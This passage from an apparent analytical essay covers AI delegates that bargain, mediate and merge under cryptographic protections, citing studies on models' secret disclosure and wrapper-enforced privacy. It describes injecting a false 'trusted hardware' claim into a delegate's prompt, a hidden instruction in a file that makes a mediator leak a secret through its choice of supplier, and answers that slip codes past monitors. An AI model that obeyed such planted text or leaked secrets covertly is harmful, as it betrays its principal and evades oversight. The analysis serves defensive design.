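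If Ana's delegate remembers the first day, buying then has a hidden cost for Ben, because it shows that he values the service highly. In equilibrium, Ana's delegate asks $3 on the first day. If Ben buys, it asks $6 on the second, and if he doesn't, it asks $3 again. Ben's delegate therefore buys on the first day only if the service is worth at least $6 to him. At a value of $7, for instance, he gains 4 + 1 = $5 by buying on both days and $4 by waiting. At $5, he gains $2 either way, and his delegate waits. There is a 40% chance that the value is $6 or more and a 30% chance that it is between $3 and $6, so Ana's average revenue is

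0.4 × (3 + 6) + 0.3 × 3 = $4.50.

If Ana's delegate forgets Ben overnight, it asks $5, the best price for a stranger, on both days. Ben no longer has a reason to hide how much he values the service, so he buys it both times if it is worth at least $5 to him. Ana's average revenue is 0.5 × ($5 + $5) = $5.

Forgetting earns Ana 50 cents but lowers Ben's average gain from $3.25 to $2.50, so together they are 25 cents worse off. Schlegel and Sun present forgetting mainly as a way to make games more efficient, and this example shows that it can also just move money to the side that forgets.

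Forgetting can even give one side a bargaining advantage. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a carpet vendor asks $10,000, a buyer offers $4,000, and each waits for the other to give in. Only the buyer has the pill, which makes them forget how long they have been haggling. They can't be worn down, so the vendor concedes. If the vendor had a pill too, both might hold out indefinitely.

Forgetting is more clearly useful when both sides want an agreement but fear what the other will do with the information later. The country that could avoid a war by letting its rival inspect its army has this fear, because the inspectors would also find its weak point. Schlegel and Sun suggest inspectors who forget what they saw once the two sides have settled, and AI delegates could play that role.

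### Whether language models respond to evidence of safety

A delegate benefits from protected hardware only if it speaks openly when that is safe and holds back otherwise. But a language model computes the same way on any machine, so its only information about where it is running comes from its prompt and its tools.

In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how ten models respond to such evidence. Each model acted for an inventor. Its prompt explained the NDAI arrangement, and a buyer's delegate then asked for the full technical details. Each model ran five times on every combination of ten inventions and four conditions, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

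| What the seller's model learned | Average of ten models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It isn't in trusted hardware | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| The prompt says it is in trusted hardware | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| The prompt says so, and an attestation check passes | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| The prompt says so, but the check fails | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

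All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than they did with the prompt alone. When the check passed, giving them proof of safety, seven models disclosed more, some only slightly. The other three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, whose disclosure dropped sharply.

Bottazzi and Park conclude that models reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. The first half of that conclusion seems too strong, since GPT-5.2 still gave away 44% of the details after the check had failed. A single unverified claim in the prompt also raised average disclosure by almost half. If Ben's side could get such a claim into the prompt of Ana's delegate, it could draw out more details without any trusted hardware.

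The scores are an imperfect measure of what the models understood. Nothing ran in real trusted hardware, and the attestation was only text. A sensible seller might also withhold some details in its first reply to bargain better, even in a secure environment. But an earlier trial was also discouraging. Language models playing the board game Diplomacy exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances when they had protected zones for negotiation than when they didn't.

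Ordinary software can check the attestation and give the model the secret only if the check passes, so Ana doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement.

### Enforcing privacy outside the model

Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCrypt*, apply the same principle to what a delegate sends out. Their system, developed at the bank J.P. Morgan, assumes that the model may produce any output at all, including the worst possible one. Ordinary code around the model, called a wrapper, enforces privacy. The system has three levels:

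- Level 1 sends data unprotected and is meant for public information.
- Level 2 retrieves data. Every entry in the database has a policy stating who may read it, and a tool encrypts the entry under that policy before the model receives it. If the model fetches the wrong entry, the recipient can't decrypt it.
- Level 3 lets the model compute on readable data. The wrapper keeps track of the entries the model has seen and encrypts the answer so that only someone who may read all of them can open it.

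The rule in level 3 blocks questions that would reveal restricted data indirectly. Suppose Ana may see her own salary and Ben's, but not Cleo's. She asks for her own salary if Cleo earns more than $100,000, and for Ben's otherwise. She is allowed to see either number, but she could work out from which one she gets whether Cleo earns more than $100,000. Ana can't open the answer, because it depends on Cleo's entry.

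The same rule would block harmless statistics such as an average salary. The design therefore allows approved tools, which are fixed programs that each compute one function and have their own policy for who may read the result.

Karthikeyan and colleagues tested the system on several hundred invented queries modelled on privacy laws. At level 3, the models chose the right data and the right tool in just over 85% of cases. They picked the wrong database in 5.5%, the wrong tool in 4% and the wrong part of the data in 1.4%, and 3.5% ended in technical errors. No protected data reached anyone who wasn't allowed to read it. The design guarantees this result if the code is correct and all the data is labelled properly, so the tests are more informative about how often the system gives a useful answer. They also show that the wrapper is necessary, because one model let through questions about who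 ranked highest or lowest despite instructions to reject them.

The system can also use homomorphic encryption to compute on data that the model can't read, but this is slow. Sorting 50 encrypted numbers took around 150 seconds.

For Ana and Ben, the default rule is too strict. A joint plan depends on both of their files, and nobody may read both, so nobody could open the plan. They would need an approved tool that outputs only the winning plan, such as a program that picks the highest sum. That works for X, Y and Z, but the program can't produce a plan that isn't on the list.

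### A language model as mediator

A language model that reads both files could suggest using Ben's idle van for Ana's deliveries. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), from Google and Google DeepMind, proposes using such a model as the mediator. The model would have limits on its inputs and outputs and explicit controls on where information flows, and it would keep nothing between sessions.

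Trusted hardware can take care of the forgetting. The harder question is whether a model that has read a secret can be useful without giving it away in its answers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* combines three defences:

- Training: an adversary disturbs the model's internal values to make it reveal a secret, and the model learns to resist.
- Monitoring: a second model reads every answer, and if it finds a secret, it has the answer rewritten without it.
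- Fixed length: the model always generates the same number of tokens, since the time it takes could otherwise reveal, for example, how many items two lists have in common.

With all three in place, leakage was negligible, even against attackers who knew which words were secret and tuned their questions to extract them. Accuracy on general tests fell by less than six percentage points.

These results cover only secrets listed in advance, mostly names and similar details that software had picked out of the documents. Ana can list her diagnosis and her budget, but not every remark from which Ben could infer them. The test may also have missed some leaks. Qwen3-8B both did the monitoring and judged whether an answer revealed a secret in different words, so it may have missed the same leaks in both roles.

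No filter can guarantee that free text is safe. If an answer has 50 places where either of two words would do, the choice of words can carry 50 bits, and a ten-digit account number needs only 34. Having another model rewrite the answer would destroy most codes in the wording, but not a code in the substance, such as which of three equally good suppliers the plan recommends. Ben could try to set one up by hiding an instruction in his file that tells the model to recommend the first supplier if Ana can pay more than $150. Attestation would confirm that the agreed model was running, but not whether it had followed Ben's instruction.

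Restricting the output does guarantee a limit on what the mediator can reveal. If it may only answer X, Y or Z, it can reveal at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per decision on average, no matter what it has read or who has manipulated it. The drawback is that it can't mention the van.

The delegates could partly achieve both by reviewing the plan before it leaves the hardware. The mediator would draft a plan, and each delegate, running in the same protected environment, would read it and could veto it. Ana's delegate would block a plan that mentioned her diagnosis, and Ben's would have to decide whether the deal was worth revealing that he has a van to spare. After a veto, the hardware would delete the draft, as it would an unsold invention. Ana's delegate might still miss a code hidden in the draft, so it should not share any file with the mediator that no sensible plan would need.

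## Which parts of a merger cryptography can replace

A mediator that reads both principals' files is close to a merged agent, except that it forgets everything after each session. The argument for a permanent merger comes from a short mailing-list post, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), which compares cooperation between two AI systems to cooperation between two companies.

Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on more agency costs, the losses from managers and staff pursuing their own interests instead of the owners'. Agency costs last as long as the company does. Two AIs could avoid them by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical scores for how good each outcome is) and transferring all their information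 and assets to it. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai thought this check would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

Tim Freeman had proposed that an AI could similarly prove what code it runs by rebuilding itself from scratch while the other side watched. Dai and others later developed the idea in online discussions under the name secure joint construction. The two AIs bargain over a design, build the new machine where both can watch, transfer their resources to it and shut down. One of them might keep its resources after the other has handed over everything. To prevent this, they program the new machine so that if Ben's side fails to transfer, it acts exactly as Ana's delegate would have, and vice versa, which means neither side loses anything by going first.

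The same method works in the game where each player can take $1 or give the other $3. Each side submits a joint plan, "both give", and a fallback, "take". If the plans match, the joint machine carries them out and both players get $3. If Ben submits anything else, Ana's fallback takes the dollar and Ben gets at most $1. Programs that read each other's code can do the same. In simple games, both methods support exactly the outcomes in which each player gets, on average, at least what they could guarantee alone. So the benefit comes from the verified commitment, and delegates may be able to get that benefit without moving everything into one machine.

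### Agreeing on the weights

The first step of a merger is to agree on how much each side's goals count. The delegates can compute these weights under MPC, for example with the Nash bargaining solution. Plan Y gives Ana and Ben 1 point more each than a coin toss between X and Z. No mixture of plans gives a higher product of gains, so Y is the Nash solution, which corresponds to equal weights.

The result depends on what happens without a deal. If Ben can start on Z alone, he already has 9 points and won't be attracted to any merger that picks Y. MPC can hide the ratings, but it can't settle whether Ben's option to start alone is a fair starting point or a threat. Either delegate can also misreport its ratings to shift the weights.

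A weighted average can itself be the wrong goal. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines one AI that wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, a merged agent would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even at 51% against 49%, and ignore the other. The AI with the worse odds would therefore refuse to merge.

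A coin toss before the merger solves this, because each goal then has an even chance of becoming the merged agent's goal. Delegates can toss the coin using cryptographic commitments, but they should hand over their assets before the toss, since the loser will want to leave.

Differences in belief cause another problem. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe and can pay $1 to try a combination. The contents are worth 3 points to either AI, and a dollar spent elsewhere is worth 2 points. Each AI is 90% sure of its own guess, but the guesses differ. Acting alone, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points from trying its guess. A merged agent that averages their beliefs gives each guess a 45% chance. It expects only 1.35 points from trying either one, which is less than 2, so it leaves the safe shut.

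Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed how to avoid such losses. Suppose a robot will divide a cake between Ana and Ben, who each value half a cake at 20 points and a whole cake at 30. Ana is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Ben is 90% sure that it will be green. With fixed equal weights, the robot cuts the cake in half and each gets 20 points. If it instead gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 points.

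To get this result, the robot multiplies each side's weight by the probability that side assigned to what the robot then sees. If the cake is red, the equal weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Ana and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Ben. Giving Ana everything now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and sharing scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, so Ana gets the cake. Critch and Russell proved that the weights must shift this way whenever the principals' beliefs differ and the agent's policy can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. With this approach, the merged agent in the safe example can try both guesses and give the contents to whoever was right, so each side again expects 2.7 points.

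However, Critch and Russell assume that each side knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its mind. Meeting that assumption requires some of the disclosure that Ana wants to avoid. An MPC protocol could compute the policy from hidden beliefs, but Ana would then be betting against Ben without knowing how sure he is. If she knew that he was 90% sure of green, she might suspect that he had already looked in the box.

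### Building the joint agent

Remote attestation is the closest digital substitute for watching the construction. For a short program that adds up ratings, it does everything Dai asked for, because the delegates can read the code and see what it will do.

A large language model is much harder to check. Attestation can show which weights are running but not what goals the model will pursue. Dai's argument applies to an AI with an explicit utility function that its builders can write down and average with another. Today's delegates have no such function. Future AIs might learn to isolate the parts of a neural network that encode its goals, but until then nobody can complete this check for a capable merged agent. If the agent keeps learning after the merger, it needs repeated checks, which brings back the permanent agency costs.

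Dai also considered leaving both AIs in place and having each rewrite itself to pursue the combined goal. They would still have to coordinate. Suppose each must choose 0 or 1, and the shared score is 10 if both choose 1, 6 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If each expects the other to choose 0, both will choose 0, although they want the same thing. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) studies when a model can treat two agents with a shared utility function as one agent.

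### Pooling information and assets

MPC can largely replace pooling information, except for finding plans that neither delegate has listed, such as one that uses Ben's idle van.

Money and other digital assets needn't move to a new owner either, because the delegates can secret-share the signing key. When they set up the account, a program on a blockchain can hold their contributions and return them unless both arrive by a deadline. This serves the same purpose as the fallback in secure joint construction.

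But no signing key controls Ben's workshop, or Ana's working hours, professional licence or reputation. The protocol can sign an order requiring Ben to make the workshop available on Mondays, but if he locks the door, Ana needs a court to enforce it.

### Retiring the original delegates

In a full merger, the original delegates shut down so they can't work against the new agent. Trusted hardware can show that a particular copy deletes itself. Schlegel and Sun discuss one-time programs, which run once and then destroy their secrets, and note that practical versions need trusted hardware. But no proof can rule out that Ben saved another copy of his delegate on a laptop before the merger.

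Taking away the old delegate's powers is easier. Once the account needs both shares of the key, a leftover copy of Ben's delegate can't spend the money, although it can still give Ben advice. In a partial merger, both principals keep their delegates anyway, because they need them for everything outside the agreement.

### How deep a partial merger can go

The most limited partial merger is a single joint decision. The delegates choose Y under MPC, the protocol signs an order to pay for it, and nothing binds them afterwards.

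A standing rule lasts longer but covers only one kind of decision. Suppose Ben handles Ana's deliveries, and she pays him a bonus each month that the average delivery time stays under a limit. Neither wants competitors to know the limit. In *zk-Agreements* (2025), a program in trusted hardware evaluates hidden terms like these and can publish proofs of the outcome. The design assumes that nobody physically tampers with the hardware, so Ben shouldn't host it. Ana and Ben don't have to negotiate the bonus every month, but they will need a new agreement if a road closure doubles every delivery time.

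In the most complete version, the delegates create a joint agent and split both its policy and its signing key into secret shares, which they hold between them. The agent might manage a $10,000 delivery budget, for example. Each week the protocol looks up the policy's action for the current situation and signs the order, revealing nothing else. Within its budget, the agent works almost like a full merger, since it follows one policy and the delegates have nothing left to bargain over. No single machine contains the policy or the key, so a thief who breaks into one machine gets only random-looking numbers.

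Such an agent has to be simple for now, because even the rented robot's policy for a 12-square grid took half an hour to plan. The delegates also have to decide who can stop the agent. If every order needs both shares, either side can freeze the budget to put pressure on the other. They could add a neutral third party and let any two of the three sign. Ben then couldn't freeze the money alone, but he and the third party could spend it without Ana.

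The costs differ most when the joint agent is a language model:

| Tool | Whom or what Ana has to trust | Cost of using a language model | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | the mathematics, her own delegate's software and, in some larger groups, enough of the others not to collude | Das and colleagues project at least 115 seconds per token for a model with 70 billion parameters | the result and anything that follows from it |
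| Zero-knowledge proofs | the mathematics and whoever vouched for the data | Song's prover for hidden prompts takes about 103 times as long as running a small model | the fact that the statement is true |
| Trusted hardware | the chip's maker and everyone with physical access to the machine | Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on an H100 | the result, some information from timing and memory use, and everything if someone breaks in |

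A zero-knowledge proof can't combine Ana's hidden data with Ben's, because whoever produces the proof has to see all the data in it. It works best as an addition to multiparty computation (MPC) or trusted hardware, for example to show that an input matches a signed record. MPC is fast enough for choosing among rated options. Only trusted hardware can run a large model on both people's data at a reasonable speed, so the deepest mergers would depend on the tool with the worst consequences if someone breaks it.

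### One sealed agent for everything

Trusted hardware also weakens the main argument for stopping at a partial merger. Ana and Ben could put all their files and signing keys into a protected machine, along with one merged agent. The agent would work for both of them and have Ana's medical history, but Ben couldn't read it. If he backed out before transferring his assets, the machine would delete her files. This would take little extra computing. If the hardware is secure, the need for secrecy alone doesn't rule out a full merger.

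The agent's actions would still reveal information. Each choice among three plans reveals up to 1.6 bits, so twelve monthly choices reveal at most 19 bits. A merged agent that made 100 such choices a day could reveal up to about 58,000 bits a year, enough for a letter of about 1,200 words. Most of this wouldn't be about Ana's secrets, and Ben would no longer have a delegate trying to exploit it. But Ben himself would still be watching what the agent buys and where it sends people. Cryptography can reduce this leakage only by adding noise to the agent's choices or restricting them, and both make the agent less useful.

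A hardware failure would do far more damage in a merger than in a single negotiation. If an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into the machine in any one year, the chance of at least one break-in over ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The attacker could take both principals' files and keys, and might be able to change the agent's goals. Secret sharing can protect the money if large payments also need a signature from each principal. Protecting the files in the same way would require running the agent under MPC, which would take minutes per token.

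Ana and Ben would also have to decide who can update the agent. If nobody can, its flaws can't be fixed. If one of them can, the agent isn't sealed against that person. They could require both signatures, but then Ben could block a repair that Ana needs.

### Losing the way out

If a partial merger goes badly, Ana's delegate can stop submitting ratings, and she still has her data and most of her money. After a full merger, she has no delegate of her own to go back to. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, an online essay, argues that an AI that a human can shut down or change seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't accept the same control. Secret sharing can either let Ana change the merged agent alone, which leaves Ben with no protection, or require Ben's consent, which takes away Ana's power to correct the agent that acts for her.

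Ana may well need to correct it. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests delegates that bargain for invented principals, found that reaching an agreement doesn't show that a delegate represented its principal faithfully. Even an honest delegate can misjudge its principal, as those in Anthropic's book market often did. Such a mistake in a monthly decision gives Ana one bad month, but in a merged agent's utility function it would affect every decision, and she would no longer have a delegate to notice it.

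To prepare for an exit, Ana and Ben could each keep an encrypted backup of their own files, and both could sign an order that returns an agreed share of the money if either leaves. These steps would not restore customers or skills that they had lost in the meantime.

An easy exit also brings back the bargaining that the merger was supposed to end. With equal weights, the merged agent picks Y. Ben could threaten to leave unless Ana's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The agent would then score Z at 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2 and Y at 6, so it would pick Z, Ben's favourite. Cryptography can carry out whatever exit terms they choose, but it can't make leaving easy for Ana while preventing Ben from using his own exit as a threat.

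### Values that refer to one person

A delegate's goals may stop making sense when they move into another agent. Suppose Ana and Ben each trained a delegate to maximise "my principal's approval", which it reads from its principal's ratings. The merged agent gets two streams of ratings, and "my principal" no longer refers to one person. A reply to *Where do selfish values come from?*, an online essay about agents that care about one particular individual, compares such values to a stored position in a file, which points to different data if someone copies the number to another computer.

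*Where do selfish values come from?* describes three ways to design such an agent. Its goals can depend on its own perceptions, they can change as it observes the world, or they can contain a fixed and detailed description of the individual. Only the fixed description is stable when the agent reflects on its own goals.

Goals that depend on an agent's perceptions can cause problems when the agent is copied. Suppose an agent cares only about its own pleasure, and after it is copied, one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent wants that copy to choose the 2 units, since either copy could be its future self. Afterwards, the choosing copy cares only about its own pleasure, so it takes the 1 unit. The agent would therefore want to change its goals before being copied.

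Before a merger, Ana's delegate should likewise replace "my principal" with a description of Ana. Cryptography can help by tying the description to a public key. The merged agent can check that a rating comes from the holder of Ana's key, and a zero-knowledge credential can show that the key belongs to one living person without naming her.

But a key can't fully stand in for the person who holds it. Ana could lose it, or someone could force her to use it. The key also doesn't settle which of her wishes should count if she wants something different at seventy than she did at thirty. Some wishes are about who decides. If Ana wants to choose her own doctor, a merged agent that picks a better one hasn't given her what she wanted.

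### Whether partial mergers would last

As the cost of joint computation falls, delegates will have reason to decide more things together. Suppose Ana and Ben could cooperate in four areas, with these yearly gains and losses in points:

| Area | Gain from deciding jointly | Loss of privacy and freedom | Net gain if the protocol costs 5 | Net gain if it costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project plans | 12 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
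| Deliveries | 7 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Household budget | 5 | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| Medical care | 2 | 6 | −9 | −4 |

They share two areas at the higher cost and three when the protocol is free. They never share medical care, because cheaper computing doesn't reduce the other losses. A partial merger could therefore grow for years without becoming a full one.

However, the areas may not stay separate. If Ana's delegate schedules a delivery for Friday and Ben's sells the van on Thursday to balance his budget, both lose. Each such link is a reason to decide two areas together. A single agent in charge of everything would avoid these conflicts, but Ana and Ben may still prefer to accept a few of them because neither wants to depend on an agent that the other might come to control.

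Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to favour central control. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never gather the knowledge scattered among people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that AI can now record much of that knowledge, transfer it and process it in one place. In their model, a headquarters and two local managers each decide how much effort to invest. Let λ be how many times more productive a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both managers' assets together, and α the share of that effort's value (without the boost) that the manager could realise alone. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

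λ > 1 + 3α.

If a café manager could realise 20% of the value alone, joint direction would have to make the manager's effort more than 1.6 times as productive. Limited processing capacity raises the threshold. With ten managers and the same 20% share, effort must become more than about 1.24 times as productive if headquarters can process information about all ten cafés, but more than about 2.49 times if it can handle only five.

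The model compares central ownership with local ownership, and only central ownership brings the boost from joint direction. MPC allows an arrangement the model leaves out, where the managers coordinate but keep their cafés and their knowledge. A manager who still owned the café would have more reason to learn what the neighbours like to eat, because that knowledge would keep its value if the partnership ended. More efficient cryptography might therefore weaken the case for full mergers, at least for decisions simple enough to compute with MPC.

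Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also name several forces that favour local control. Signals take time to travel, even contracts between machines can't cover every contingency, and privacy law can block large pools of data. People may also want humans to make certain decisions, even if that is less efficient. They also cite research showing a shift away from local control in American retailing, where the share of sales and jobs in single-shop businesses fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007 as national chains spread. A chain can buy a shop but not a person like Ana, so delegates that represent companies seem much more likely to merge fully than delegates that represent people. Shareholders who dislike the result of a merger can also sell their shares.

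Competition could still push people to merge further than they would choose to. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* argues that a company whose workers were all AIs loyal to its chief executive would avoid most internal coordination costs and could grow far larger than today's companies. It finds no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why one AI shouldn't control everything, and predicts that some countries will try this with their own economies. In the table, a rival pair that merged fully would gain 26 points before losses, compared with 24 for Ana and Ben. That 8% advantage may not matter to two people with a shared project, but it could decide which of two companies survives, and cryptography doesn't protect a company from a more productive rival.

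Secure multi-party computation (MPC) might remove part of one obstacle to a single merged agent. Dai suspected that if AIs merged by rewriting their own goals, the process might stop with two large groups, because no trusted third party would remain to verify the last merger. MPC lets two groups compute a joint decision without a third party, but it can't show that either group has rewritten its goals.

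For Ana and Ben, the more likely danger is a gradual loss of independence. After five years of joint deliveries, Ben may have sold his second van, and Ana's delegate may no longer know what other carriers charge. Leaving would then cost much more than in the first year, even if the agreement still allowed it. They could set an end date for each joint area, keep deposits in place past that date, and have their own delegates regularly price the alternatives.
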